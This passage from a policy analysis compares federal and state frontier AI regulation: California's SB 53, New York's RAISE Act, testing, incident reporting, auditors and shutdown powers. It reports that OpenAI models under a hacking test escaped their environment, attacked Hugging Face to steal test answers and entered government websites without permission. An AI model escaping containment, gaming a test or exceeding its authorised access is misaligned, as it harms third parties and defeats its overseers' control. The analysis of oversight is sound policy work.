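| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compared the laws before and after the change. FPF's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed thresholds that could have brought different companies under each law. Its *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (January 2026) described the laws' scopes as identical apart from a few qualifiers, such as New York's requirement that the model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

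The remaining conflicts are easy to manage. A company that reports an incident on the tenth day complies with California's law but breaks New York's, so it will report to both states within 72 hours. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, says Illinois has since adopted a similar framework.

As state laws become more alike, both the complaint about a patchwork and Brandeis's argument that states can experiment with policy become weaker. States that copy one another try fewer policies, and New York dropped its most distinctive one, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

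California may soon diverge again. In November, Newsom released recommendations for stricter laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

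### Testing a model before release

The federal government is much better placed than the states to test models for dangerous abilities. The NSA can compare a model's hacking skills with classified knowledge of real attacks, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has direct experience with developers' unreleased safeguards. California's SB 53 does not require the state to test models.

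California can get some of the expertise it lacks by hiring or consulting people who have it. Rob Reich, one of Newsom's advisers on the November recommendations, had been a senior adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. One of Ziosi's co-authors now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. Classified test results are harder to get, because former officials aren't allowed to take them when they leave.

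The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. According to the group's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A complaint against OpenAI in September 2026 supports part of this criticism. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on the allegation. The group made its accusation before any state official did so publicly, but it could do so only because OpenAI's commitments were public. Nobody outside government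 can check a company's conduct against the federal testing framework in the same way, because the White House has not published it.

The federal government and California both want private auditors to do some of the AI safety checks. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a non-binding plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). California has passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

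An auditor depends on what the company lets it see. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been the company's contact with two outside groups helping to review a security incident. OpenAI said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell auditors.

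When federal and state governments don't share test results, a state may buy a model without knowing what federal testers found. For example, if the NSA discovered that a model was unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, a state health department could still connect the model to its own network, unaware of the finding. The federal government is less affected because it can read the frameworks and transparency reports that California makes companies publish.

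### Learning of incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

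The attack looks like the sort of event that SB 53's reporting duty was meant to cover. But at a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold". This is probably because the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, regrets the narrower law.

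The federal government did no better, because it had no general reporting duty. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. By 30 September the company had notified 100 other organisations affected by its models' misbehaviour, according to Duball. Its models had also got into government websites in Australia and the United States without permission.

State and federal investigators then pursued OpenAI at the same time. Reports of a widening Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers appeared on 30 September, and Bonta announced a subpoena to OpenAI the next day. He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). State and federal investigators may request many of the same documents from OpenAI, but having both involved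 makes it less likely that a case will be dropped because one government loses interest.

SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but there is no public evidence that any report has reached CAISI or another federal evaluator. The state has published no agreement with CAISI about sharing them, and the number of reports it has received is not public. Its first anonymised summary of the reports is due in 2027.

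Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* shows that the office handles SB 53 through its cybersecurity centre. The page also describes the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which state and local governments exchange warnings about cyberattacks. That network could carry a warning that a model had attacked a server, but it is less suited to a report that a model had deceived its developer, because a network administrator would have nothing to block.

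Each level therefore holds information that the other may never see:

| Information | Who holds it | Can the other level see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests of hacking ability | The NSA and other federal agencies | States cannot, without clearance and federal consent |
| CAISI's tests of models | The Commerce Department | States can see only what CAISI or the company discloses |
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Companies, which must publish them | Federal agencies can |
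| Incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | Federal agencies can, if the office sends them |
| Summaries of risk from a company's internal use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not as a matter of course, since the office must limit access to staff who need to know |

The last row matters most for recursive self-improvement, because companies would use their unreleased models to build better ones. California would receive the summaries every few months, but the people best qualified to interpret them would mostly work at CAISI.

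### Holding a developer to limits on use

A company is in a stronger position to limit how customers use its model if it has several of them. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping its limits on autonomous killing and mass surveillance, California's purchase gave the company business and some public support. A single national buyer could have put much more pressure on Anthropic.

This helped Anthropic but did little to preserve its limits on military use. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including xAI, that had accepted "all lawful uses", so its soldiers and analysts can use those companies' models without Anthropic's restrictions. Critics of divided authority warn that vendors will choose lenient buyers, and a similar problem arose here when the Pentagon chose more lenient vendors. California cannot change that through its own purchases, and it has no authority to regulate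 how the Pentagon uses AI. Only Congress can set binding limits for the military as a whole.

States have more control over what the public can do with a model. California used its general laws against Grok's sexual images while federal agencies were buying Grok, and xAI changed the product the same week the state opened its investigation. xAI was also under pressure from press coverage and foreign governments, so California can take only part of the credit.

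If the two governments don't share what a company tells them, the company can also describe its safeguards differently to each. The GSA could have asked xAI whether it had given Bonta and federal buyers the same account of its image tools. That would have made a false answer to either government easier to detect.

### Stopping a model quickly

Commerce showed in June that the federal government can take a model off the market within hours. No state has comparable power. Bonta could ask a court for an injunction, but he would need evidence of a legal violation and probably at least several days.

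California may gain its own power to shut down AI models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but he returned to the idea in September (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

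Two governments that can each block a model are more likely than one to stop a dangerous model, but also more likely to stop a safe one. Suppose each government would miss a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time and wrongly stop a safe model 5 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Both would miss the dangerous model 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and at least one would stop the safe model 9.75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

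Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. A needless shutdown might delay work by a few weeks, while a model that helped someone release a pathogen could kill thousands of people. That favours letting a second government shut a model down, provided the shutdowns are short and a court can review them quickly. The benefit shrinks if both governments tend to make the same mistakes. If both relied on the company's account of its model, for example, a false account would probably mislead them both.

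A California shutdown order would raise legal problems that Commerce did not face. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so the state could easily serve an order on them, but obeying it might cut off users in every other state. If federal agencies lost access too, the United States would probably argue that California was interfering with federal operations. California could reduce that risk by exempting federal users, though a company might not be able to separate them from other users in time, just as Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners in June.

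Divided authority does the most harm when agencies don't communicate. California might receive an urgent incident report that it has no power to act on, while Commerce, which does have that power, hasn't seen it. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to warn an authority of emergencies within 24 hours, but the developer chooses which authority, and could choose a local police department that would not know how to stop a model.

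### What the parties want

President Trump called in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" to replace fifty state regimes, and his administration has since pressured individual states. According to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, Tennessee legislators cut back a frontier model bill after the White House intervened, and supporters of a Missouri AI liability bill faced the possible loss of $900 million in federal broadband money. The administration let states go ahead with child protection rules for companion chatbots.

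This pressure divided Republicans. The White House opposed one Republican state lawmaker's bill, which applied only to frontier developers and capped penalties at $1 million. The lawmaker said it was especially important to defend states' rights against a president of his own party, The Next Web (2026) reported.

State attorneys general have mostly defended their own authority. In May 2025, forty of them, from both parties, signed a letter opposing the proposed ten-year moratorium. Bonta has gone further and said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, whether during testing or after release. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

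Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 but said it would have preferred a federal standard. OpenAI opposed the law, but in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

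Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated an early version of the Joint Commitment before the companies met Trump, and called the result "a start". OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the signatories would have to make their promises more specific. Both companies have reasons to prefer voluntary commitments, but neither man ruled out binding rules later.

### Arrangements that keep both levels

Congress could set a federal floor, a minimum that every developer must meet, and let states add to it. In the 2025 report that preceded SB 53, California's experts said that states could protect people while leaving room for federal action with "a comparable degree of protection", according to Government Technology. A floor would protect people in states with no AI law, but it would not give companies the uniform rules they want, because each state could still add different requirements.

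Under the Clean Air Act, California may ask federal permission to set stricter vehicle emission standards, and other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets. An AI law could make a similar compromise by letting states choose between the federal standard and one stricter alternative. The Clean Air Act arrangement proved vulnerable in June 2025, when Trump signed resolutions cancelling several of California's permissions. An AI statute could guard against this by setting the conditions under which a state qualifies, so that states would not need yearly or presidential approval.

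The federal and state governments could avoid much of the duplicated work by accepting each other's tests. If CAISI had tested whether a model helps people make biological weapons, California could accept the result and ask only for tests that CAISI had not run. An auditor on California's register could do the audit that a company promised the White House. The two governments would need to agree on which version of a model a test covers and how much of the result a state may see. They would also need to monitor who pays the auditor, to avoid the inflated results seen in cannabis testing.

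California and CAISI could start sharing incident reports without a new law, since SB 53 already permits the state to send them. A written agreement could require the Office of Emergency Services to forward urgent reports within a few hours and CAISI to reply with its assessment. Federal agencies already sponsor security clearances for some state officials, such as those who work on terrorism, so a few officials in Sacramento and Albany could get clearances to read classified findings about a model and advise their governors without revealing the details.

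Both governments would have to share information for the exchange to last. California is unlikely to keep sending sensitive reports to an administration that uses them to argue against the state's laws, and a federal agency won't share test results with a state that might have to disclose them in court. The agreement could limit each side to using the information for safety.

Congress could also require agencies to give reasons for a supply-chain-risk designation in a form that states can read. Under Section 3252 the secretary has to explain a designation to congressional committees, but not to state buyers. An unclassified summary could tell them:

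- which products and versions the designation covers;
- whether the agency fears sabotage, a data leak or a supplier's contract terms;
- whether the risk exists in ordinary office work or only in military systems.

Such a summary for Claude would have shown California's security officer that the dispute concerned military uses and trust in the supplier. If the Pentagon had found a hidden flaw that leaked users' data, the state would have had good reason to stop buying. The Pentagon could object that even a short explanation might reveal intelligence sources, but a statute could let it withhold those details after showing them to a judge. Agencies would also have to disclose their reasons before any lawsuit, which might have exposed earlier some of the gaps Lin found in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.
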